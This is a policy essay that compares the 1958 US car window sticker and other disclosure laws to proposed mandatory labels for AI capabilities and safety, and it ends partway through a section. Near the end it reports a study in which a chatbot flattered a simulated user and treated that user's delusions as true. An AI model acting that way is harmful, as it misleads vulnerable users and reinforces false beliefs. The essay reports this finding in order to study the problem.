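# The Monroney window sticker as a model for mandatory capability and safety labels on AI systems

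## What the car window sticker is and what an AI label would be

The Monroney label is the window sticker that federal law requires on new cars in the United States. The manufacturer issues it, the law sets its contents, and the dealer may not remove or alter it before the buyer takes the car home. It is named after A. S. "Mike" Monroney, the Oklahoma senator who sponsored the *Automobile Information Disclosure Act* (1958). The label began as a price disclosure, and in later decades Congress added fuel use, the origin of parts and crash safety.

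An AI label modelled on the car sticker would be a short, standardised statement, required by law, of what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves. Its drafters would have to decide, as Congress did for cars, who issues the label, which products carry it, what goes on it, who does the measuring and who checks. Congress made those decisions during a dispute over prices, which explains much of the sticker's design.

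### Price packing

Carmakers in the 1950s sent their dealers a list of suggested retail prices, but buyers rarely saw it. Dealers could quote almost any figure as the list price, and some inflated it so they could appear to give part of it back. The trade called this price packing, or "the pack". William McCune, a Ford dealer from Kittanning, Pennsylvania, described it to a Senate subcommittee in April 1958. Dealers added charges beyond the normal markup on the wholesale price, then offset them with an "overallowance", an offer for the buyer's old car that exceeded its value. The plaintiffs in *Gunn v. FCA* (2023), a class action over car delivery charges, filed his testimony with their complaint, along with much of the congressional record from 1955 to 1958.

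Suppose the factory suggested $3,000 for a sedan and the buyer's old car was worth $800. At list price, the buyer would hand over the old car and $2,200. A dealer who packed the price by $500 would quote $3,500, offer $1,200 for the old car and collect $2,300. The buyer would pay $100 more but believe he had gained $400 on the trade-in. A $500 pack was realistic. Harry Seim of Bettendorf, Iowa, asked a manufacturer for its suggested prices, then wrote to Monroney that dealers had packed the models he was considering by $150 to $700.

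Other buyers could not get the suggested price. Clarence Carpentier of St. Louis wrote to General Motors in January 1958 to ask what the company suggested for a four-door Chevrolet Biscayne with a few extras. By late March the customer relations department had sent him two letters, neither of which gave the price. Both referred him back to his dealer, though in the second the department acknowledged that Chevrolet did prepare a suggested list price.

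An honest dealer who published the factory's figures could no longer pretend to give more than a trade-in was worth, and he lost customers to rivals who could. A few dealers published the figures anyway. Buster Doyle, a dealer in Wewoka, Oklahoma, ran an advertisement headed "Sans Bunk" that gave Ford's suggested delivered prices. But one dealer publishing the figures did not change what other dealers quoted. Walker Williams, a vice president of Ford, told the subcommittee that neither dealers nor manufacturers had found a way to end the practice themselves. This was the best argument for a legal duty, because a rule that bound every manufacturer put no honest seller at a disadvantage.

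### From dealers' complaints to a labelling bill

The chairman of the Senate commerce committee appointed the subcommittee in March 1955, under Monroney, after dealers complained about their treatment by the manufacturers. Writing a label was not its original aim. *The Automobile Marketing Practices Study* (Senate Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, 1956) lists its early subjects, which included "bootlegging", in which franchised dealers sold new cars at a discount to unauthorised resellers, and "phantom freight", a delivery charge above the real cost of delivery. The subcommittee sent a questionnaire to the country's dealers, about 42,000 in all, and tabulated 19,113 replies. Of the dealers who replied, 13,749 wanted a congressional study or federal legislation. Asked what caused bootlegging, 10,992 named pressure from the factory to take more cars than they needed.

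Hearings followed in 1956, and the manufacturers voluntarily accepted what Monroney counted as 49 major reforms. One was the end of phantom freight, which he said had cost buyers outside the Detroit area some $212 million a year. Ford's lawyer disputed the saving, saying the companies had lowered the charge for some buyers and raised prices for others. The subcommittee spent 1957 on car finance and insurance before turning to the price of the car itself. Ten years later Monroney opened another round of hearings, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Unfair Competition and Discriminatory Automobile Marketing Practices* (1968). He began by recalling that the original concern had been the imbalance of power between manufacturers and dealers, and described the labelling law as the part of the work that had helped the general public.

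When Monroney first proposed a sticker, around 1955, the presidents of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler reacted with what he called mild disapproval. By April 1958, when car sales had slumped, General Motors and Ford both supported the principle of the bill, although Williams warned that it might lead to broader regulation. The Better Business Bureaus also supported it, and the National Automobile Dealers Association, which had helped to draft it according to Business View Magazine (2017), urged Congress to pass it at once. The used-car dealers objected to one entry, the name of the dealer who first received the car. The Justice Department declined to appear, and Monroney believed it feared that published list prices might harm competition.

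The bill had near-unanimous support partly because it required so little. Dealers could still sell at any price, and the Senate committee said the purchaser would simply "start the negotiations with the minimum necessary information". The Senate passed the bill on May 14, 1958, and President Eisenhower signed it on July 7. "It will re-establish confidence of the public in auto dealers," Monroney said at the time, according to Scott Cooper in the *Oklahoma Gazette*. Some dealers remained unconvinced. Nat Shulman, who sold Buicks in the 1950s and later owned a Chevrolet dealership, argued in WardsAuto that the sticker gave manufacturers too much power over dealers.

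### What the 1958 Act requires

Section 3 of the Act places the duty on the manufacturer, a term that includes assemblers and importers. The manufacturer must fix the label securely to the windshield or a side window before it delivers the car to any dealer. For a new model that reaches dealers ahead of its launch, the deadline is the launch date. The entries must be "true and correct", and the manufacturer must set them out clearly, distinctly and legibly. The original text requires:

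- the make, model and serial or identification number;
- the final assembly point, which for an imported car means the port of entry;
- the name and business address of the dealer who is to receive the car;
- the city or town of delivery;
- the method of transport, if someone drove or towed the car from the assembly point;
- the suggested retail price, the suggested price of each factory-fitted option, the amount charged to the dealer for transport, and the total of the three.

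The delivery entries, which look odd now, are left over from the fight against bootlegging. Monroney reasoned that a buyer in Los Angeles would be wary if the sticker showed that the car had first gone to a dealer in New England, and that a car driven across the country was no longer new. The price entries mattered most. While the bill was before Congress, *U.S. News & World Report* printed a sample tag for an imaginary "Family 8" sedan, listing $3,000 for the car, $550 for accessories and $90 for freight. Under the Act, that car's sticker would end with a total of $3,640, and a dealer who quoted $4,100 would have to explain the difference.

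None of these entries concerns performance. A buyer in 1958 could learn from the sticker where the car was assembled and what the radio cost, but not the car's gas mileage or how well it protected passengers in a crash.

The transport entry also shows how a true statement can mislead. The law requires the sticker to show what the manufacturer charged the dealer for delivery, even if delivery actually cost a different amount. General Motors averaged its charges across regions, and its lawyer, A. F. Power, worried at the hearings that the public would mistake the figure for the actual freight cost. The committee replied in its report that it neither approved nor disapproved of how manufacturers set the charge and only wanted it disclosed. Sixty-five years later, the plaintiffs in *Gunn v. FCA* alleged that the maker of Jeep and Ram vehicles was hiding profit in that charge. If they are right,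 the company could have printed the figure the Act requires and still misled buyers about what they were paying for.

Monroney's bill originally covered buses, trucks and trailers as well as cars, but he dropped them at the request of General Motors and Ford. The companies argued that truck buyers order to a specification and know the market, and that bus operators negotiate directly with the manufacturer, so neither would learn anything new from a price label. The Act therefore defines an automobile as including "any passenger car or station wagon". It counts a car as new until title passes to the first person who buys it for a purpose other than resale. The duty thus protects ordinary retail buyers, who were the least able to find out the price themselves.

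### What later laws added

Today's sticker combines information required by several laws. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required a fuel-economy label on new cars. The American Automobile Labeling Act of 1992 required manufacturers to state how much of a car's equipment comes from the United States and Canada, starting with cars built from October 1994. Neither requirement is part of the 1958 Act. *Every New Car Has A Sticker Most Buyers Don't Know*, Dan Mihalascu's November 2026 guide for car buyers, lists fuel economy, crash ratings and the origin of parts among the things to look for on the window sticker.

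Crash safety was the last addition to the sticker. In 2005 Congress amended the *Automobile Information Disclosure Act* (1958) itself to require the one-to-five-star ratings that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, assigns under its New Car Assessment Program. Cooper dates their arrival on the sticker to 2007. The amended Act sets out how to display the ratings in much more detail than the 1958 text did for prices. The manufacturer must show the number of stars in a graphic that also indicates the highest possible rating, explain what the crash-test data mean, and refer the buyer to further sources. The safety panel must cover at least 8 percent of the label or measure at least 4½ by 3½ inches, so a manufacturer cannot comply by printing a poor rating in tiny type at the bottom.

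Under the same amendment, if NHTSA has not tested a car or has not rated it in one or more categories, the manufacturer must say so on the sticker. Without this rule, an untested car would have a blank where the stars go, and a hurried buyer might not notice. Such a rule would matter even more for AI, where a developer can choose which tests to run and which results to publish. A reader who finds no result for some danger cannot tell whether the system passed, failed or was never tested.

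The additions also put test results on the sticker. In 1958 every entry was *declared*, meaning that the manufacturer copied it from its own records and an inspector with access to those records could check it. Fuel economy is *self-tested*, meaning that the manufacturer measures it by a method the government prescribes. The crash-test stars are *government-tested*, meaning that a public body runs the tests and assigns the stars, and the manufacturer only prints them.

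| What the buyer sees | Required by | Who produces it | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the car, assembly and delivery | 1958 Act | Manufacturer, from its records | Declared |
| Suggested prices, transport charge and total | 1958 Act | Manufacturer, from its records | Declared |
| Fuel economy | 1975 law | Manufacturer, by a prescribed test | Self-tested |
| Share of US and Canadian parts | 1992 law | Manufacturer, from its own and its suppliers' records | Declared |
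| Crash-test stars | 2005 amendment | NHTSA | Government-tested |
| Statement that a car is not rated | 2005 amendment | Manufacturer, according to whether NHTSA has rated the car | Declared |

The price, mileage figure and safety stars on the sticker look equally official, but they can go wrong in very different ways. A false price is a lie or a clerical error. A false mileage figure may come from a badly run test, or from a sound test that does not resemble ordinary driving. The manufacturer has no part in scoring the stars, but the buyer depends on the agency having had the time and money to test that model.

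### The AI terms

An AI *model* is a large mathematical network that a company has trained, usually on a great deal of data. The broadest models are called foundation models. The Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026) described them, when announcing a transparency bill, as the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It added that the public generally cannot find out what data went into them or how companies tested them.

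People usually use an AI model as part of a *system*, which also includes standing instructions, tools the model can operate (such as a web browser), filters that block some requests, and the on-screen interface. The same model can be used in a homework helper, a bank's customer-service assistant and a programming tool, and behave differently in each. The *developer* trains and releases the model. The *deployer*, sometimes the same company, builds it into a product or service for others. They resemble a carmaker and a dealer, except that a deployer often changes the product substantially before anyone uses it.

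An *evaluation* is a test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, that lets testers compare models. The result also depends on the *test setup*, which includes the wording of the prompts, the tools, the amount of computing allowed, the scoring method and the number of attempts. A model will usually solve more problems with ten tries at each than with one. Developers commonly publish their results in a *system card* or *model card*, a long report that accompanies a release.

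The phrase "AI label" already has another meaning in Washington. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, would require providers of generative AI to attach a clear and conspicuous disclosure to covered content that their systems produce. That label would go on the output, such as a picture or a video, so that viewers know where it came from, whereas the equivalent of a window sticker would go on the system itself.

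### The food label and the car label

Politicians who want a label for the AI system itself have tended to compare it to food packaging. In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI after reports that chatbots had encouraged self-harm among children. They called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and asked the companies to commit to timely and consistent disclosures when they release models (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2025).

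Earlier that month Representatives Sarah McBride and Jay Obernolte had introduced the READ AI Models Act, which also borrows the idea of the nutrition label. According to the Office of Representative Sarah McBride (2025), the bill would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to design a template for documenting and evaluating AI models. McBride's office presented it as help for schools, small businesses and local governments that lack the staff of a large technology company. Using the template would be voluntary, and each organisation could adopt only the sections relevant to its work. By contrast, every car manufacturer must issue the window sticker, and a manufacturer with no crash rating to report must say so on the sticker rather than omit the section.

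Neither the senators nor the two representatives mentioned the car sticker, but it is probably a better model for a compulsory AI label than the nutrition panel on food. A car, like many AI systems, reaches its user through a second business that has its own reasons to describe it misleadingly, and the 1958 Act was written for that arrangement. The car sticker also shows crash-test stars, which a public agency produces and the maker must display even if they are unflattering, while the nutrition panel has no equivalent.

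Today's AI system cards only partly fit the car sticker's three kinds of entry. The model's name, version and release date are simply declared, but most of the test results are harder to classify. The developer measures them itself, as a carmaker measures fuel economy, but usually with a test setup of its own choosing. Carmakers all follow the same procedure to report miles per gallon, whereas two AI developers who report a score on the same benchmark may have allowed different tools and a different number of attempts. A buyer who compares their scores could easily pick the weaker system.

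## Setting the label's purpose: what car labels and other disclosures have achieved

The label's purpose determines whether that buyer's mistake counts as a failure of the label. The U.S. Congress described the aim of the 1958 Act as "full and fair disclosure of certain information", a phrase that doesn't specify what the disclosure should achieve. A disclosure law can serve at least three purposes, and each needs its own evidence.

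The obvious purpose of a label is to help buyers choose. A school might pick a homework helper because its label shows fewer wrong answers than a rival's. To show that a label helps buyers choose, researchers would need to find that people who see it buy different products, or pay different prices, than similar people who don't. Surveys in which buyers say they like the label would not be enough.

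A label can also push makers to improve their products. A developer might fix a weakness to avoid publishing it, even if few customers read labels, as long as journalists, rivals or large customers do. If labels have this effect, products should improve after labels are introduced, and faster than similar products without labels. Someone would have to measure the improvement separately from the label's score, because makers can learn to do well on a test without improving the product.

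Finally, a label puts a company's claims on record. If a dated, published claim turns out to be false, a customer, competitor or regulator can hold the company to it, even if no buyer read the label before purchase. Success would be measured by the corrections, refunds or penalties that would not have happened without the published claim.

### Whether the 1958 Act helped carmakers collude

The main economic dispute about the 1958 Act is whether it helped carmakers collude on prices. Smith (1980), in *The 1958 Automobile Information Disclosure Act*, re-examined a 1975 claim by the economists Stanley Boyle and Thomas Hogarty that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were colluding and that the Act had made the collusion work. A sticker on every car listing its price and equipment makes it easy for companies in a price-fixing agreement to spot a partner secretly undercutting them. Boyle and Hogarty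 wanted Congress to repeal the Act or offset its effects. The Justice Department had opposed the bill in the House in 1958, partly because it thought the law would help manufacturers control what dealers charged.

For each year from 1957 to 1971, Boyle and Hogarty fitted a formula that predicted a car's list price from its comfort, its performance and whether it had power steering or power brakes. They then tested whether the same formula fitted all three companies. They found no significant difference between the companies in any year except 1958 and 1959, and they took this uniformity as a sign of collusion.

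Smith's main objection was that competition also produces uniform prices. If the sticker made cars easier to compare, a company that charged more than its rivals for the same quality would lose sales until it cut its price. Boyle and Hogarty's test could not distinguish such competition from a cartel.

He also thought they had accepted uniformity too easily. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with few cars. Many of the measurements also rose and fell together so closely that the formula could hardly separate their effects. Smith calculated that the chance of missing a real difference was above 10 percent in all but two of the 13 years, and above 50 percent in most of them. Another economist, Phoebus Dhrymes, had dealt with the overlap by first combining the measurements into a few independent ones, and he consistently found that the companies' pricing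 formulas differed in various years between 1953 and 1964.

A successful cartel should also have raised prices. But quality-adjusted new-car prices rose 15.6 percent between 1957 and 1971, while consumer prices overall rose 43.9 percent. The largest yearly increase, 4.9 percent, came in 1957–58, before the Act could have had any effect.

Smith then tried a different method, using share prices. If the Act had made collusion easier, investors should have expected higher profits and bid up the companies' shares as the bill advanced. For each company, he used monthly returns from the 18 months before and the 18 months after the year of the bill's passage to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. From that relationship he predicted returns for December 1957 to November 1958. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

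Over the full 12 months, the three companies' combined abnormal return was too small to distinguish from chance. When Smith excluded December 1957, a month of unusually poor returns, General Motors' return became statistically significant, but the combined return was still not significant. He warned that excluding a month after seeing its results biases the test towards finding an effect.

He put more weight on which companies gained. He calculated how much a permanent 1 percent price rise, about $31 a car, would have added to each company's profits if sales had held steady, and compared these amounts with the abnormal returns over the 11 months.

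| Company | Profit gain from a 1% price rise | Abnormal return, January–November 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 12.7% | 48% |
| Ford | 17.4% | 22% |
| Chrysler | 49.5% | −6% |
| American Motors | Not calculated | 149% |

Chrysler had the thinnest margins of the three and should have gained most from a cartel, but its shares did worst. American Motors, which Boyle and Hogarty had assumed was outside any cartel, did best. It was selling small cars just as demand for them began to rise quickly. Changes in the number of cars sold explained 66 percent of the variation in abnormal returns, although the sample was only four companies.

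The methods gave different results because each depended on a choice that the data could not settle. Boyle and Hogarty took the lack of a detectable difference as proof that there was none, and Dhrymes got the opposite answer by handling the overlapping measurements differently. In the share-price test, a single month changed the result for the largest company. Smith conceded that the size of the abnormal returns could not by itself rule out either collusion or competition. His case against collusion rests on the order of the gains, which is fairly strong evidence.

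Smith also suggested, but did not test, that the Act might have helped both manufacturers and buyers by discouraging bootlegging. This could have protected dealers who offered advice and servicing from cheaper, unauthorised lots that offered neither.

None of this work measured whether price packing stopped or whether buyers paid less, so the dispute doesn't settle whether the Act achieved what Monroney wanted. The work does show that competitors read labels too, so AI developers who had to publish comparable results would inform one another as well as their customers.

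### Fuel economy and crash ratings

The evidence on buyers is better for fuel economy. *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) reports two experiments with people shopping for a car. In the first, research assistants approached customers at seven Ford dealerships between December 2012 and April 2014. A tablet computer randomly assigned about half of them to receive extra information about the cars they were considering. The tablet calculated fuel costs from each person's mileage and expected gas price, then compared them with familiar purchases. For instance, choosing a Ford Fiesta over a Crown Victoria would save one driver $8,689 over the car's life, or 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. The second experiment gave similar information online in March 2015. The researchers later asked participants what they had bought, which gave them a final sample of 375 buyers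 from the dealerships and 1,489 from the online group.

At the start, only 47 percent of shoppers in the dealership experiment and 33 percent in the online one correctly reported which of their two favourite cars had the better fuel economy. Yet those who received the information bought cars that were, on average, no more economical than the control group's. Allcott and Knittel could rule out, with 90 percent confidence, an improvement of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one. Right after the online session, participants who had received the information leaned slightly towards the more economical of their two cars, by the equivalent of moving from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. They also rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did, but this effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey.

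Only 22 percent of those who completed the first survey answered the second, which weakens the dealership result. In both experiments, new cars already carried the official fuel-economy figures, so Allcott and Knittel could measure the effect of adding personalised information but not the effect of removing the label.

An error by two carmakers allowed a closer test of the label itself. In November 2012, after a government audit, Hyundai and Kia admitted overstating the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The labels on unsold cars changed at once, with no change to the cars themselves. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2019) compares prices of the corrected models with those of similar models whose ratings had stayed the same, using records of new-car sales across the United States from August 2011 to June 2014.

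Gillingham and colleagues found that prices of the corrected models fell by 1.2 percent, or $294 on average, but found no clear fall in the number sold. Buyers therefore responded to the label, but much less than they would have if they had fully counted the cost of fuel. With future costs discounted at 4 percent a year, each extra dollar of lifetime fuel cost lowered the price by only 15 to 38 cents (16 to 39 cents in a later draft). The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about driving, gas prices and interest rates. Several earlier studies, most of which relied on changes in gas prices, found that buyers valued fuel savings almost in full.

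The comparison included unaffected Hyundai and Kia models, so general damage to the brands is an unlikely explanation. But the correction was national news, and an unpublicized change to the sticker might have had a smaller effect. Together, the two studies suggest that a simple official number somewhat influences what people will pay, and that explaining it more vividly adds little.

The Hyundai and Kia case is also good evidence that labels are useful for putting a company's claims on record. The two companies agreed to compensate people who had already bought cars labeled with the wrong figures. Those buyers benefited even if they had never looked at the label, because the government could check the published figures and the companies could not deny having issued them.

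The effect of crash ratings is much less clear. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle safety ratings among the disclosures with well-documented failures, but it cites a general critique of disclosure and gives no figures on car sales or design. That is too little to show whether the ratings changed what people bought or how companies built cars. A convincing test of the effect on sales would follow a model whose crash rating changed while the car stayed the same, as happened with fuel economy ratings at Hyundai and Kia. The effect on design is harder to test, because researchers would need to know whether cars became safer in real accidents or only in NHTSA's crash tests. They would also have to separate the effect of the sticker from that of the ratings themselves, which NHTSA was already issuing before Congress required manufacturers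 to print them on the sticker.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years the best evidence that disclosure can improve a product came from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county passed an ordinance, effective January 1998, requiring restaurants to display their latest health inspection grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California.

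Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than they would have with a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness. Admissions fell by 20 percent, which they took as proof that kitchens had become cleaner.

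The 20 percent figure became influential. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had adopted restaurant grading since then, and found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates they identified. Ho and colleagues began to doubt the result while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They calculated that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect.

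Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the records back to 1983 and forward to 2009, and found that Southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the grade cards appeared. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies, they found nearly identical falls in illness. The method therefore cannot show that grading reduced illness in Los Angeles.

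Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's statistical model, which used other digestive disorders as a second comparison. The model assumed that these disorders and food-related illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to California as a whole, but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have affected neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded by asking in their title whether grading in one county had really cut illness by 20 percent "Across All of Southern California". Such spillovers are possible, but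 they do not explain why admissions were falling years before anyone posted a grade.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades still stands. But the hospital data were the reason for ruling out lenient inspectors. Without that result, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient grading or both. Similarly, if AI developers' published safety scores rose every year, the public would need another measure, such as reports of actual harm, to know whether the systems had become safer.

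The hygiene studies also bear on whether disclosure should be mandatory. Jin and Leslie found that voluntary posting worked almost as well as mandatory posting in Los Angeles, but they cautioned that restaurants may have expected posting to become mandatory. Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary grade cards in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections there led to a grade posted online. A voluntary AI label, such as the template in the READ AI Models Act, could leave similar gaps.

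### The case against mandated disclosure, and when it works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of mandated disclosure, which they have called a "spectacular failure". They argue that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that such laws produce. Home loans are a typical example. Shen and colleagues note that American borrowers may face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending. Disclosure appeals to lawmakers, whether or not it is useful, because it seems cheap and offends few people, as the near-unanimous support for Monroney's bill showed.

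*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) reports that even these critics made an exception for restaurant grades, treating them as a promising model for other policies. They later expressed doubts about the illness figure. A letter grade is easy to read, but Ho also concluded that New York's grades were unreliable because inspectors differed so much from one another, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

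Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil took a more hopeful view in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, which examined 18 disclosure policies. They too found that disclosure often fails, because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. They argued that it works when people change their behaviour because of the information and companies then respond to that change as the policy intended. The information should therefore be simple and reach people when they are making a decision.

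The original car sticker met the first condition unusually well. The buyer saw the price while standing next to the car and could use it minutes later to argue with the dealer. But Fung, Graham and Weil's leading example was restaurant grading, and Ho and colleagues point out that their case for it relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The two conditions are still a sensible way to judge a proposed label, but they are no longer supported by a clear case in which disclosure made people healthier.

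### Three gaps in AI disclosure

Shen and colleagues apply this literature to laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. Their main example is California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. They identify three gaps between what such laws are meant to achieve and what they can achieve. The same problems would affect a label about capabilities and safety.

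A *specification gap* is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her books. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but not which works. Google answered that its datasets "may include" such material, which is probably true but doesn't tell the novelist whether her books were used. Test scores can have the same gap. If a developer trained a model on the questions in a benchmark, the model's score is a poor guide to how it will handle new problems. A label that gave the score without addressing that possibility could mislead readers.

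The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Outsiders can rarely confirm a claim about training data by questioning the finished model, and government agencies employ few people with the expertise to investigate. Honest disclosure may even be worse for a company than silence, since admitting the use of copyrighted books gives their authors grounds to sue. Shen and colleagues see a similar weakness in American food labels, which regulators seldom check.

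The *impact gap* remains even if the information is useful and true. To close it, readers must understand the information, have alternatives, and make choices that push companies in the right direction. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to this may have no alternative. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting sesame was less risky than leaving it out. An AI developer penalized only for missing warnings could likewise attach every warning to every system.

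The first responses to AB 2013 fit this account. OpenAI and Google posted short, general statements. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and did not make clear how the information would help consumers. Whatever the merits of the trade-secrets claim, xAI's point about consumers is fair, because the law never settled what its disclosures were for.

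### The purpose an AI label could serve

The most realistic purpose for an AI label is to put a statement on record, because this does not require millions of people to read and understand test results. The statement does have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 mentioned publicly available data, data from partners and data from users, which is too broad for anyone to disprove easily. If a label instead stated that version 4.1 of a system had refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in a named test on March 3, with web browsing switched off, someone with access to the same version and test could rerun the test and challenge the result. Someone would still have to check the label, since the Hyundai and Kia error came to light only because the government tested a car.

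A label might also lead developers to improve their systems, mostly through readers other than ordinary consumers. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can turn technical details into advice. Large customers could also influence developers. If a hospital network refused to buy any system without a published test result for medical errors, developers would have a reason to run the test and do well on it. The restaurant dispute is a reason not to judge a label's success by its own scores.

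Helping individual buyers choose is the least promising purpose for an AI label. Drivers know miles per gallon and can convert it into dollars, yet the correction of Hyundai and Kia's mileage ratings changed prices by only about 1 percent. A benchmark score is much harder to interpret. An AI label could help buyers more by stating plain facts that the seller knows and the buyer does not, such as which model a product runs on. The suggested price was such a fact in 1958, and buyers needed no training to use it.

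## Deciding what carries the label and when it must be reissued

A published claim is useful as a record only if people can tell which product it describes. A new car's identification number ties each sticker to one physical car. The sticker must be on the car by the time it is delivered to the dealer, and the buyer can remove it after taking possession.

Of these features, only the deadline carries over easily to AI, because a developer can publish a label before releasing a system. The other features depend on the product leaving the company. An AI system usually runs on the company's computers, and one copy may serve thousands of customers over the internet. The closest thing to an identification number is the version name, but a company can change the system without changing the name. And since the customer never takes possession, the duty has no obvious end. A school that subscribes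 in January may be using a different system by June without having bought anything new.

The price and identification number on the sticker are specific to the car on the lot, but the crash-test stars come from another car of the same model, because the test wrecks the car. Buyers can rely on the stars because the factory builds every car of that model to the same design. An AI label would be similarly reliable only if the system people use matches the one the developer tested.

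### How AI systems change after release

The best-known early evidence against that assumption comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, a result that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites as a warning to businesses that build on such models. The June code also contained more formatting mistakes, so the fall doesn't mean that GPT-4 had become five times worse at programming. But a formatting mistake was enough to break a customer's product if its software ran the code automatically.

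According to *Test Before You Deploy*, the fall happened without any version change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were explicitly different. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI gave the versions separate dated names, but software that requested only "GPT-4" moved from one to the other.

To find out how often models change when their names suggest they haven't, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. An endpoint is an internet address where other companies' software sends requests to a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words, or parts of words, of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers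 flagged only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's usual variation.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate at Fireworks, a hosting company, was 2.2 a year, and they detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nearly all the changes, 34 of the 37, affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. The published files stay the same, but the companies that host them can compress the model, alter its settings or run it on different equipment. When the researchers asked about the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

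This method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether a user would notice. In one case the cause was probably a superficial change in how the system turned the model's output into text. A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used prompts for which a model was almost equally likely to give either of two replies, so that even a tiny alteration would make one of them more likely. Of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days, eight changed persistently. The provider Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes. The company had retired a model from the developer Mistral and begun answering requests for it with an entirely different one. A label for the old model would have been wrong for every customer who kept using the old name.

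Some changes are accidents. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. In the same year, users of the social network X received altered versions of xAI's chatbot Grok three times because someone had changed its standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

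*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying measurement for a safety label. The researchers had one AI model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, and recorded how ChatGPT responded over 20 turns. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. Another project had run the same opening prompts in August 2025 on the ChatGPT-5 endpoint that OpenAI offers to outside software, and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in October, they found roughly the reverse ratio.

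The comparison covers only 14 conversations per model and uses another AI model as the grader. But the results for the older ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the two dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the change. The change was an improvement, so a label from August would have made the October system look far more dangerous than it was.

### What the label should describe

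Drafters could attach the label to a whole family of models, a dated version of one model, a complete system as configured for use, or a single customer's deployment.

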